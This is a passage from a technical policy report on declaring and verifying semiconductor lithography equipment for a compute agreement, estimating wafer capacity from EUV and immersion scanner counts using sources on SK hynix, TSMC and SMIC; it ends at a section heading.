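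The definition for a declaration can therefore be much wider than the one for export controls. It can include every EUV scanner and every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay, owner or product. An inspector can see whether a scanner uses water under its lens, but can't see its overlay. The definition would also cover the Chinese-made immersion scanners that Tom's Hardware says are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026. No overlay or throughput figures for them are public, so outsiders couldn't tell which band they belong in. Fabs that make only older chips might receive fewer visits, but they should file the same records, because otherwise a state could shorten its list by misdescribing what a fab makes. The definition would still miss nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. BIS already controls the more precise ones, and a declaration could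 add them if chipmakers began to use them for advanced processors.

Other classes of tool are harder to define. The American entry for TSV etch tools covers machines designed to cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. Many entries for deposition tools describe the film instead of the machine. One entry on the Dutch list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), describes an insulating film 6 to 20 nanometres thick, laid over gaps less than 24 nanometres wide. An inspector cannot check these film properties by looking at an idle tool. For these classes, states could agree on a list of model names and revise it every year, keeping the technical description for models not yet on the list.

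### What to record for each machine

Each machine needs its own entry in the declaration. A declaration that listed only a total, such as 85 immersion scanners, would be nearly impossible to check, because an inspector who found one machine couldn't tell whether it was among the 85.

The serial number stops a state from showing inspectors the same machine at two sites or quietly replacing one machine with another. Inspectors can also compare it with the vendor's records. Someone could move a serial plate to another machine, so the entry should also include the serial numbers of the main modules, such as the light source and projection optics.

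The exact model matters because machines with similar names differ in speed. The NXT:1980Di can process 275 wafers an hour and the NXT:1980Fi can process 330, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. If a state declared only "NXT:1980", it could pass off the faster model as the slower one and hide a sixth of the machine's capacity.

The throughput configuration covers differences between machines of the same model, including upgrades since delivery. It would list the nameplate throughput, any productivity packages, and the active software options. Export controls have started to cover such additions. The Dutch list includes equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled immersion scanner by 1% or more, and the American rule of December 2024 covers hardware and software for the same purpose. That rule also treats a software key as equivalent to the product it makes usable, but leaves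 keys that activate dormant features to existing policies. Because such a key could speed up a scanner without a new part, the record should show which features are active as well as what hardware is installed.

Recording each machine's site and bay (the area of the fab where it stands) makes it harder to list a scanner at a factory for car chips while running it at one for processors. When BIS invited comments on its 2022 controls, one respondent warned that Chinese chipmakers might resell all or part of a production line to a company making military products. BIS agreed that transfers within China were a concern, but replied that such transfers already needed authorisation and that equipment vendors typically have staff on site. With an address for each machine, inspectors could check for such transfers directly. Recording the bay also allows short visits, because an inspector can pick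 five entries at random and ask to see those machines without touring the fab. A competitor could work out a fab's layout from a complete set of bay numbers, so states could seal this field until a visit.

Recording the installation date prevents a state from claiming that a machine started work in November when it had run since March, which would hide eight months of output. The entry should also give the delivery date, because if many machines have been delivered but not installed, the state may be preparing to expand quickly.

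Recording each machine's status shows how many of the listed machines could be producing chips. A state that wants its capacity to look small has a reason to put machines in the less active categories, so the upper bound on estimated output should include nearly all of those machines.

| Status | Meaning | Counts towards the ceiling? | What a false entry could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crated | Delivered but still packed | From the earliest date it could be ready | A machine already at work elsewhere |
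| Being installed | Assembly or testing under way | From the earliest date it could be ready | Production during a supposedly slow installation |
| In production | Processing wafers for products | Yes | Little, as this status gives the highest capacity |
| Research | Developing processes, not making products | Yes | Sale of chips from a research line |
| Idle | Able to run but switched off or waiting | Yes | Production between inspections |
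| Decommissioned | Permanently unable to print wafers | No, once inspectors have confirmed it | A stored machine that could return to work |

Idle and research machines matter more for the consistency check. If a state said a third of its scanners were idle, inspectors would need evidence from the machines to test the claim.

### Refurbished machines, spares and machines on the move

A refurbished scanner should keep its original serial number and entry, with a new configuration and installation date. If it could get a new identity, a state could report one machine as scrapped and leave the rebuilt one off the list. When one working scanner is built from two old ones, it is less clear which entry to keep. A simple rule would be to keep the entry of the scanner that supplied the projection optics, which are extremely hard to replace. CNAS describes optical systems as a chokepoint that Germany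 controls.

Some fabs keep an old scanner for spare parts. It can't print wafers, but it could if someone put the missing parts back. Such a machine should stay on the list as idle until inspectors have seen that its main modules have been destroyed or installed in other declared machines.

Modules that aren't installed in a machine need entries too. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that a buyer could evade capability-based controls by importing restricted components separately and assembling them at home. They think this is much harder than buying a complete machine, so they would control complete machines first and add vital components in later legislation. A Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the Dutch rules already cover specially designed parts, software and technology exported for servicing, as well as machines. In the United States, under BIS guidance,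 the licence for a complete machine covers its normal parts, but parts shipped as spares or for stock need their own licence if the control list requires one. A declaration could likewise include installed modules in the machine's entry and list stored ones separately. Spare parts for light sources are probably routine, but a spare set of projection optics would need an explanation.

A tool in transit could be missing from both states' lists, since the sending state may remove it weeks before the receiving state adds it. To prevent this, the sender should keep the entry open until the receiver confirms arrival, and both should report the shipment. The American HBM rules of December 2024 include a similar check. In some cases, an exporter that sends memory to an outside packaging firm must compare the number of units sent with the number that come back in finished packages. The exporter must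 resolve any gap of more than 1% before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days if it can't. A 1% tolerance is reasonable for memory chips, but it would allow three of 300 scanners to go missing, so a scanner list should have no tolerance.

### When to report a change

A state should promptly report any change that adds capacity or that inspectors could not reconstruct afterwards. These changes include a machine's dispatch, arrival, move to another site, first use in production, and theft or loss. They also include large upgrades and the removal of a light source or projection optics. Seven days would be a workable deadline for most of these reports. A new scanner takes months to install, so a week's delay hides almost no output, but a two-month delay could make a missing machine much harder to trace.

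Decommissioning a machine or moving it between sites requires advance notice, perhaps 30 days, because inspectors may want to watch. Once a machine is in pieces, they can't easily tell whether any parts are missing.

Other changes, such as a move to a new bay within the same fab, a small upgrade, or a switch between production and research, can wait for a periodic update. The 90-day interval in the draft superintelligence treaty would suit these. Short idle periods need no separate notices, because the ceiling already counts idle machines and a fab's scanners may stop and start many times in a week. The update could instead give each machine's total idle hours.

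## Converting EUV scanner counts into wafer capacity

### From scanners to wafers

A list of EUV scanners gives a number of machines, but a limit on chip production needs a number of wafers. Exposures connect the two. An average month has 730 hours (the 8,760 hours of a year divided by 12). A scanner that exposes R wafers an hour, and is fit to run for a share A of all hours, can therefore make R × 730 × A exposures a month. If a fab has N such scanners and each finished wafer needs E EUV exposures, its EUV capacity in wafers per month is

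W = N × R × 730 × A / E.

This is the capacity Cᵢ of one group of tools in the rule about the slowest group. It is installed capacity, the output the scanners could sustain if they never had to wait for wafers. In a fab with several scanner models, inspectors would add up R × A for each machine instead of multiplying by N.

SemiAnalysis does the same calculation in reverse for its equipment forecast, using each scanner type's throughput, uptime and rework rate.

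The state declares N, but different parties know the other terms. ASML publishes a nameplate figure for R, but the actual speed depends on settings the chipmaker chooses. The chipmaker and ASML's service engineers should both know A. Older figures on SemiWiki put availability at just under 90% for all EUV scanners and about 93% for the NXE:3600D, which ASML was then introducing. An error in A has little effect, since using 95% instead of 85% raises the result by only 12%. E depends on the chipmaker's process, and outsiders have to estimate it.

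### Why scanners run below their nameplate speed

ASML's current standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, has a nameplate throughput of 220 wafers an hour. According to *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by ASML staff, that figure is based on a wafer with 96 full-size fields (the rectangles that a scanner exposes one after another), a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and a clean light-collecting mirror.

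The dose is the amount of light energy that reaches each patch of resist. A given dose of EUV light contains relatively few photons, and random variation in their number roughens the printed pattern. A chipmaker can reduce this roughness with a higher dose, but each field then takes longer to expose. At nameplate speed, one wafer takes 16.4 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that half of this time is spent on exposure and half on moving and aligning the wafer. Doubling the dose would then lengthen the cycle to 24.5 seconds and cut throughput to 147 wafers an hour.

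Wafer output also depends on mirror cleaning, pellicles and field size. EUV light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into plasma, and some of the tin settles on the collector mirror and dims the light. In 2020, the lithography writer Fred Chen wrote in *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day* that cleaning the mirror took a few days of downtime every couple of weeks, though he was describing older machines. Many fabs also protect the mask with a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off it. Because the mask is a mirror, EUV light crosses the pellicle twice, so a pellicle that transmits 90% of the light on each pass loses nearly a fifth of it overall. Products with smaller fields need more fields per wafer, so the scanner has to stop more often.

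Rework, in which a fab strips and reprints a faulty layer, affects E instead of R. Some wafers also break or fail late in the process, after they have used scanner time. E is therefore higher than the number of EUV exposures in the process design. For example, if the design has 20 exposures, the fab repeats 5% of them, and 5% of wafers fail at the very end, then each finished wafer uses 20 × 1.05 / 0.95, or about 22 exposures. Chipmakers don't normally publish these rates.

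### How many EUV exposures a wafer needs

For processors, the public figures agree fairly well. TSMC first used EUV in a version of its 7-nanometre process, for up to four layers, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* reported a projection of more than 20 for the 3-nanometre process. Chen cites 15 for 5 nanometres. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel says that 20 of the roughly 70 lithography layers on a 3-nanometre wafer use EUV. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells such estimates.

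ASML's averages are similar. In an investor presentation, *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, Harchandani (2024) expected 19–21 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2025 and 25–30 by 2030. "Advanced" includes everything from 7 nanometres down, so the newest processes probably need more than the average. In January 2026, ASML described customers moving from 4 to 3 nanometres, which would have raised the average during 2026. Twenty is still a reasonable round figure for 2025 and 2026.

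Some layers need two exposures. ASML's forecasts, however, can overstate the number of passes, because they count one exposure on a High-NA scanner, a newer EUV type with a wider lens aperture, as two ordinary ones. A wafer with 26 exposures on ASML's scale, ten of which stood for five High-NA passes, would go through an EUV scanner 21 times. The difference matters little so far. ASML announced in September 2026 that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, and TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix aim to use it by 2028 for DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, which is also used in HBM. A declaration should treat High-NA machines as a separate group with their own values of R and E.

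EUV exposures per wafer are much harder to estimate for DRAM because memory makers differ widely. Harchandani expected an average of five in 2025 and 7–10 by 2030. Citing Korean press reports, TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* gives four EUV layers for SK hynix's 1b generation and five or more for the next generation, 1c. Micron's equivalent of 1c reportedly had only one when Lee (2025) described it, and Samsung had cut its planned number by 30%. If two firms own identical sets of EUV scanners, but one needs five exposures per wafer and the other needs one, their EUV capacities differ by a factor of five. The firm with one EUV layer has to make its other fine layers with immersion scanners, which an EUV count leaves out.

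### Twenty scanners and three answers

If a state declares 20 EUV scanners in a fab whose wafers each need 20 EUV exposures, the fab has one scanner for each exposure a wafer needs. Its monthly capacity in wafers therefore equals the number of exposures one scanner can make in a month.

At the nameplate speed of 220 wafers an hour, with no downtime, the formula gives 160,600 wafers a month. At 90% availability, it gives about 145,000.

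ASML's 2019 planning rule, quoted in Chen's 2020 post, gives a much lower answer. It allots one EUV scanner per layer for about every 45,000 wafer starts a month, so 20 scanners support about 45,000 starts if each wafer needs 20 exposures. That works out to 62 wafers an hour per scanner. But scanners were slower then. According to Maas and colleagues, the two models in production around that time had nameplate speeds of 112 and 135 wafers an hour, so the rule implies that a fab would get 46–55% of nameplate. At the same share, 20 scanners rated at 220 wafers an hour would support 73,000–88,000 wafer starts a month.

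The lowest of the three estimates, 25,000 wafers a month, comes from *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026). The highest is more than six times as large, for the same scanners and the same process. If an agreement allowed this state 50,000 wafers a month, the fab would be at more than three times the limit by the highest estimate and at half the limit by the lowest.

### What the SK hynix order shows

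Chen inferred his figure from a purchase. In March 2026, SK hynix disclosed that it would buy EUV scanners from ASML for 11.95 trillion won, or about $8 billion. Chen took this to mean about 40 machines. Press reports had SK hynix planning to add at least 100,000 wafers a month by early 2027 and to use five EUV layers in its 1c memory. Chen assumed that half of the order, 20 machines, would serve this expansion. He pictured them in streams of five, with one machine for each layer. Twenty machines make four streams, so each stream must handle 25,000 wafers a month, and so must each machine in it:

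100,000 wafers × 5 exposures / 20 scanners = 25,000 exposures per scanner.

This comes to 833 wafers a day, or 43 an hour if the machine runs 80% of the time.

The calculation gives the minimum speed each scanner needs, which may be lower than the speed it can reach. If a firm bought twice as many scanners as it needed, the calculated speed of each would be halved. To estimate how fast the scanners can run, Chen assumes that SK hynix bought no more than necessary. He argues that if each could expose 1,111 wafers a day, 15 would have been enough, so the true figure must be lower. Even if all his assumptions hold, the result is a range of about 25,000–33,000 exposures a month per scanner.

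The number of machines is the most doubtful assumption. *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines* (Tom's Hardware) cites the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of about 30, and *SK Hynix orders €6.9B in EUV tools* (van Gerven, 2026) gives the same number. At the price Patel uses, roughly $340 million each, $8 billion would buy only about 23. If SK Hynix ordered 30 machines, half of them would have to make 33,000 exposures a month each. If it ordered 23, half would have to make 43,000 each.

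The published terms also don't specify that half of the machines are for those 100,000 wafers. According to Reuters, an analyst expected the order to equip two plants, one in Cheongju and one in Yongin, and SK hynix has until the end of 2027 to complete the purchase, months after the date Chen uses for the expansion. Van Gerven quotes an analyst at the bank ING who saw a "pull-in element" in the order, meaning SK hynix was buying early to secure its supply. TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026) also describes the order as a way to get priority from ASML. Counting machines bought early or for a later phase makes the others look slower than they are.

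SK hynix already had about 20 EUV scanners in September 2025, some of them for research, according to TrendForce (2025). If these take on part of the new work, the new machines need to do less. But moving existing production from 1b to 1c takes scanner time without adding wafers. Converting 200,000 wafers a month from four exposures to five would take as much extra scanner time as making 40,000 new wafers a month at five exposures each.

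Chen suggests that very high doses could explain such low throughput. Dose alone is an unlikely explanation, because slowing a scanner from 220 wafers an hour to 43 would take more than five times the reference dose. He also suggests that uptime or utilisation could be around 20% or lower, partly because of cleaning. Uptime that low is hard to reconcile with ASML's availability of about 90%. It seems more likely that fewer than 20 of the scanners are meant for those 100,000 wafers. Chen acknowledges that his numbers would not reflect actual productivity if the filing is wrong.

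### What scanners have done in production

Maas and colleagues provide better evidence because they report actual exposures on ASML's machines. Their chart puts the cumulative number of wafers exposed on EUV scanners at 59 million at the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. ASML had shipped 127 of these scanners by the start of 2022 and 181 by the end of that year. Dividing the year's 52 million exposures by the average of those two totals gives about 28,000 exposures per scanner per month. This is a little low because some of the new scanners were not yet running. Dividing by only the 127 older scanners gives 34,000, which is too high because some of the new ones were already running.

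Individual machines differ widely from the average. Fifty-one scanners each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022, or over 41,000 a month, so the rest averaged about 21,000 at most. The best machine, an NXE:3600D, exposed more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week. At that pace it would expose 88,000 a month, or 76% of what the model's rated speed of 160 wafers an hour would allow. Some of the slow machines were probably new, used for research or short of work, so the average is a poor guide to what a fully loaded scanner can do.

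Output per scanner has also risen. The same chart implies only about 12,500 exposures per scanner per month in 2019, less than half the 2022 figure. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024) reports that TSMC had ten times as many EUV scanners in 2024 as in 2019 but produced thirty times as many EUV wafers, or about three times as many per scanner.

TSMC's production offers a rough test of Chen's figure of 25,000 exposures per scanner a month. Its reported 3-nanometre capacity was 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* infers about 90,000 for the 2-nanometre process by the end of the year. At 20 exposures each, these wafers need about 5.2 million exposures a month, which would take more than 200 scanners at Chen's rate. TSMC had 56% of the world's EUV scanners in 2024. If it has the same share of the 250–300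 that Patel estimates were in place worldwide in early 2026, and of this year's deliveries, it has roughly 180–210. Chen's rate would therefore leave almost none for its 5- and 4-nanometre lines, which also use EUV. At 45,000 exposures per scanner, about 115 scanners would be enough. The share and the capacities are both uncertain, but 25,000 looks too low for TSMC.

The table converts each figure into the capacity of the 20-scanner fab.

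| Basis | Wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Nameplate of 220 wafers an hour, no downtime | 160,600 |
| Best week of a single scanner in 2022 | 88,000 |
| Patel: 75 wafers an hour, 90% availability | 49,000 |
| ASML's 2019 planning rule | 45,000 |
| SemiAnalysis: 10 scanners for 15,000 3-nanometre wafers | 30,000 |
| Average of all EUV scanners in 2022 | 28,000–34,000 |
| Chen's inference from the SK hynix order | 25,000 |

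The SemiAnalysis estimate in the table is some years old and reflects the light power and uptime of machines at the time. For a busy fab with current machines, between 45,000 and 90,000 seems most plausible. A ceiling has to be higher, so inspectors could use either the full nameplate or the best machine's 76% applied to the newer model, which gives about 120,000. The lower ceiling of 120,000 would be more useful but riskier, because a fab with a low dose and a steady supply of wafers might exceed it.

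### Scanners per gigawatt of data centres

AI companies often state their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power, so an agreement might do the same. In his interview, Patel estimates that making the chips for one gigawatt takes about three and a half EUV scanners. Using Nvidia's Rubin generation as an example, he estimates that a gigawatt requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 exposures each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million. He puts total exposures at about 2 million but doesn't give the number for the other wafers.

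The formula can fill the gap. With 15 exposures per 5-nanometre wafer and ASML's average of five per DRAM wafer, the total is

1,100,000 + 90,000 + 850,000 = 2,040,000 exposures.

A scanner that exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year. Dividing the number of exposures needed for one gigawatt by this figure gives 3.45 scanners, which matches the estimate of three and a half. Because the calculation uses yearly exposures, three and a half scanners can supply one new gigawatt every year for as long as they run.

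The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. The same 2.04 million exposures would take 1.1 scanners at full nameplate speed, 3.8 under ASML's 2019 rule and 6.8 at Chen's rate. The 20-scanner fleet could therefore supply from 3 to 19 gigawatts a year if chipmakers divided it between processors and memory in the right proportions. DRAM accounts for over 40% of the exposures, so inspectors who counted only the scanners in processor fabs would miss a large part of the requirement. The DRAM share is also the least certain part of the calculation. If each DRAM wafer needed only one EUV exposure, as Micron's reportedly did, Patel's estimate would fall to 2.3 scanners.

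His wafer numbers are harder to check. At about sixty large dies to a wafer, 55,000 wafers hold 3.3 million dies, or only about 300 watts of data-centre power per die. Nvidia's older H100, which has one large die, draws up to 700 watts, not counting cooling or the rest of the server. To explain the difference, defective dies, central processors and network chips would have to take up more than half of the 3-nanometre wafers. This is possible, but 55,000 looks high, and a lower figure would mean fewer scanners per gigawatt.

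Patel expects about 700 EUV scanners worldwide by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI, which he says they won't be. But each wafer will need more exposures by then. At the midpoints of ASML's forecasts for 2030, the wafers for one gigawatt would need about 3 million exposures, which takes 5.2 scanners at the speed Patel assumes. The 700 scanners would then be enough for about 135 gigawatts a year. Faster scanners could make up the difference, and Patel says he leaves such improvements out for simplicity. A treaty that fixed a number of scanners per gigawatt would have to revise that number regularly.

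### What a state would have to disclose

For processors, the number of exposures per wafer is known to within about 10%, while estimates of scanner productivity differ by a factor of six. A state could therefore narrow the estimate of wafer capacity most by disclosing each scanner's monthly exposures and running hours. Dividing exposures by hours gives the scanner's actual speed, which includes the effects of dose, field size, pellicle and a dirty collector. The chipmaker wouldn't have to reveal these details, which competitors would like to know.

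ASML evidently has much of this information, since Maas and colleagues reported the best day of a single machine and how many machines had passed half a million wafers. Inspectors could also time a batch during a visit. A batch of 25 wafers takes about 7 minutes at 220 wafers an hour and 20 minutes at 75. An operator who expected the visit could slow the machine by raising the dose, so the timing would be useful only alongside records from other days.

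The state would also have to disclose how many EUV exposures each of its processes uses and how many wafers it starts in each. A state that wanted its capacity to look small would overstate the exposures per wafer. Laboratories that take chips apart can provide a partial check. For example, TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* identifies EUV patterning in SK hynix's 1a memory at the first level of metal and at the landing pads for the storage cells. TweakTown reports one EUV layer for that generation. The two may be consistent, because one exposure can print both features. A finished chip therefore doesn't directly show how many times the wafer went through a scanner, and inspectors would need the fab's process records to determine the number.

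Availability, rework and lost wafers matter less, and a state could report them as annual averages. Suppose the records for the 20 scanners show 110–130 wafers an hour and 85–92% availability, the process design has 19–21 exposures, and rework is 2–4%. Ignoring lost wafers, the formula gives between 62,000 and 90,000 wafers a month. If a memory fab had the same scanner records but didn't disclose its number of EUV exposures, which could be anywhere from one to five, the highest estimate would still be about seven times the lowest.

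## Converting immersion DUV scanner counts when layers are exposed several times

If a state has no EUV scanners, inspectors would have to apply the same capacity formula to its immersion DUV machines. But the number of immersion exposures per wafer varies much more, from about six for an older chip to about sixty for a 5-nanometre-class one, because a fab may have to expose the same layer four or five times.

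### How one layer comes to need several exposures

An immersion scanner can print parallel lines in a single exposure only if their pitch, the distance from one line to the next, is at least about 76 nanometres. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that the finest metal lines in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. SMIC therefore has to build those lines in stages.

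The simplest method, called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), repeats the expose-and-etch cycle. The designer splits the pattern between two masks, with every other line on each. The fab exposes the first mask and etches its lines into a hard film. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, exposes the second mask so that its lines fall in the gaps, and etches again. Two exposures halve the pitch, but any misalignment between them (overlay error) shifts one set of lines towards the other. According to a layer-by-layer analysis on SemiWiki, 14-nanometre processes use LELE for their first three metal layers.

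Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the overlay problem by printing the lines only once. The scanner prints temporary lines at twice the final pitch. A deposition tool covers them with a thin film, and an etch tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each line. Another etch removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls for each printed line, which halves the pitch.

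Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses those walls as the temporary lines for another round, producing four lines for each one printed. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) by printing lines at a pitch of 128 nanometres and dividing that pitch by four to reach 32.

SADP and SAQP each need only one exposure to make the lines. But the lines are long and unbroken, and a circuit needs many short, separate ones, so the fab uses another exposure to mark where to cut them. If the cuts are too close together for one mask, the fab divides them among several, each with its own exposure. On SMIC's finest layers, most of the exposures are for cuts.

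SMIC calls its successive 7-nanometre-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. SMIC doesn't publish its exposure counts, so SemiWiki inferred the ones below from images of finished chips. Self-aligned LELE is a hybrid in which a film protects the first set of lines from overlay errors in the second.

| Method | Exposures for lines | Exposures for cuts | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LELE | 2 | Usually none | 2 | First three metal layers at 14 nm |
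| Self-aligned LELE | 2 | 1 | 3 | Third and fourth metal layers of N+2 and N+3 |
| SADP | 1 | 3 | 4 | First two metal layers of N+2 |
| SAQP | 1 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | First metal layer of N+3 |

By this analysis, the first four metal layers together take 14 exposures in N+2 and 14 or 15 in N+3. Yet Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply that N+3 fits the same basic circuits into about 18% less area. An inspector who tracked exposures per wafer would hardly notice the improvement, because SMIC achieved it largely through tighter circuit layouts and extra deposition and etch steps.

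An EUV scanner can replace most of these exposures. When TSMC presented its 5-nanometre process in 2019, it wrote in its paper that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, though its speaker said more than three, according to SemiWiki.

### Immersion exposures at each node

Names such as 28 and 7 nanometres label generations of manufacturing process, or nodes, and no longer match any dimension on the chip. The most detailed public count of immersion exposures per node dates from 2014. In *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, gave six lithography steps at 28 nanometres, eight at 20, 23 at 10, and 34 at 7 if the fab used only immersion. With EUV, the 34 would fall to nine.

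The 34 steps cover only seven layers, one of which needs nine masks. The figure is probably a minimum, because a fab may also use immersion scanners for some less demanding layers. However, ASML wanted to sell EUV machines, and van den Brink was forecasting a process that nobody had yet put into production. In the eeNews Europe interview *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, he suggested that some layers could take as many as 13 passes. Tom's Hardware still gave the figures of 34 steps and nine masks in 2026, but it may have repeated ASML's numbers.

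A separate estimate supports the total. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges* quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who counted 50 passes through lithography machines of every kind at 28 nanometres, 66 at 16 or 14, and more than 80 at 7 without EUV. Moving from 28 to 7 nanometres adds over 30 passes, compared with 28 in van den Brink's count. Nearly all the additional passes would be on immersion scanners, so the two counts agree well.

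The two sources agree less well at 14 nanometres. Van den Brink's slides list the same metal pitch for this node as for the 20-nanometre node, which suggests about eight immersion exposures. Gartner counts 16 more passes at 14 nanometres than at 28, which would bring the total to 22 immersion exposures if all the added passes used immersion. The true number is probably between 8 and 22.

TSMC never put a 5-nanometre process without EUV into production, so its immersion exposures can only be estimated. WikiChip puts TSMC's 7-nanometre process at 87 masks and estimates that 5 nanometres would have needed 115 without EUV. Adding the 28 extra masks to van den Brink's 34 gives 62 immersion exposures, or about 60. WikiChip's figures are only approximate. It believes that 11–13 EUV masks replaced about 35 immersion layers, which should leave over 90 masks, but it puts the total with EUV at 81. SemiWiki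 has lower totals, with 78 masks at 7 nanometres and 70 at 5, of which about 15 are EUV. If each EUV mask replaced three or four immersion masks, the same method gives 56–71 exposures.

The next table applies these numbers to one scanner that runs nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, or about 200,000 exposures a month.

| Node | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per scanner per month |
|---|---|---|
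| 28 nm | 6 | 33,000 |
| 14 nm | 8–22 | 9,000–25,000 |
| 7 nm, no EUV | 34 | 5,900 |
| 5 nm, no EUV | About 60 | 3,300 |

The same machine can therefore support ten times as many wafers at 28 nanometres as at 5.

### What 90 scanners could make

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute tried to estimate China's capacity from its scanner purchases. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 70%, or roughly 90. At 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, each scanner could make 2.4 million passes, and all 90 could make 216 million. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that these machines could sustain "several million" 7-nanometre-class wafer starts, presumably per year.

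They don't give the number of immersion exposures per wafer that they assumed. With the numbers above, the result is

216 million / 34 = 6.4 million wafers at 7 nanometres, or

216 million / 60 = 3.6 million wafers at 5 nanometres.

Even if all 80 or so lithography passes on a 7-nanometre wafer used immersion scanners, the 90 machines would be enough for 2.7 million wafers, so "several million" fairly describes what they could do at that speed. The total could be somewhat higher, since Fedasiuk and Torres say most of the machines belong to a class that can process 275–330 wafers an hour. At 330, each scanner could make 2.9 million passes a year.

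SMIC's actual capacity is much smaller. Patel and colleagues estimated it at 45,000 advanced wafers a month for the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. The scanner calculation gives about twelve times that with 34 exposures per wafer and about seven times with 60. The 34-exposure figure is the fairer comparison, because SMIC's advanced chips in 2025 were mostly 7-nanometre-class. The calculation also covers only the 90 scanners bought in one year. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's whole immersion fleet at several hundred, so the full gap is wider.

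### Why the gap is so large

Exposing 540,000 wafers a year 34 times each takes about 18 million exposures, which eight scanners could make at the rate Fedasiuk and Torres assume. SemiWiki reports that SMIC openly has at least nine of ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i. In theory, those nine could do nearly all of SMIC's advanced work.

The 90 scanners went to several companies, which mostly make chips other than advanced processors. KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins* gives SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.06 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. By area, that equals about 470,000 wafers of 300 millimetres, so SMIC's advanced lines account for about a tenth of its capacity. The memory maker CXMT also needs immersion scanners, and Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 300,000 wafers a month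 by the end of 2025.

However, these other products need fewer scanners than one might expect. If the rest of SMIC's capacity were all at 28 nanometres, with six immersion exposures per wafer, it would need 13 scanners at the same rate. This is a high estimate, since many of SMIC's older products need no immersion at all. If each CXMT wafer needed ten immersion exposures, a number chosen only for illustration, CXMT would need 15 scanners. With the eight for SMIC's advanced lines, the total is 36, far fewer than 90.

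Real scanners are slower than this. Planned downtime and breakdowns explain little of the difference, since SemiWiki reported in 2022 that DUV machines were available about 95% of the time. But scanners also wait for wafers, change masks and run below their rated speed. ASML's old planning rule implied that EUV scanners achieved about half their nameplate throughput. If the same were true of immersion scanners, the number needed would rise from 36 to about 70. Other firms, such as Hua Hong, could account for the remaining 20 machines bought in 2024, but probably not for the several hundred in the whole fleet. Either the exposure counts for older chips and memory are much too low, or many scanners are doing little or no work.

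There is direct evidence that some machines are idle. In Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun says that the company bought some key equipment before it could get the supporting tools, so some of this equipment might not become part of a production line in 2026. Zhao didn't say whether it included scanners, but they are the machines that a firm facing new export controls would most want to secure. SMIC could have scanners in storage even though it reported using 93.5% of its capacity in 2025, because a scanner without the supporting tools presumably doesn't count as capacity.

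Poor yield can contribute to the gap only through rework and lost wafers, because both sides of the comparison count wafers rather than working chips. A wafer full of defective dies uses as much scanner time as a perfect one.

Fedasiuk and Torres cite a target of 1.6 million processor dies for Huawei in 2026. With sixty large dies to a wafer and a yield of 25%, Huawei would need about 107,000 wafers. At 34 exposures per wafer, that is 3.6 million exposures, which would take one and a half scanners at the rate they assume, or three at half that rate. A fab would need more machines in practice, to allow for breakdowns and to match scanners to layers. Even so, making a year's supply of AI processors would use only a small part of China's fleet, so a count of the fleet is a poor guide to how many of these processors China makes.

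The figure for SMIC's capacity may also be wrong. Patel and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but other estimates are lower. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who put SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in 2025, with Huawei taking about 15,000. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that output in all of China was below 20,000. The bank UBS estimated 30,000–50,000 for 2025, but Tom's Hardware takes that range to include 22- and 28-nanometre lines. If the true figure is 20,000, the scanner calculation is too high by a factor of 27.

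### SMIC's newer process and its expansion

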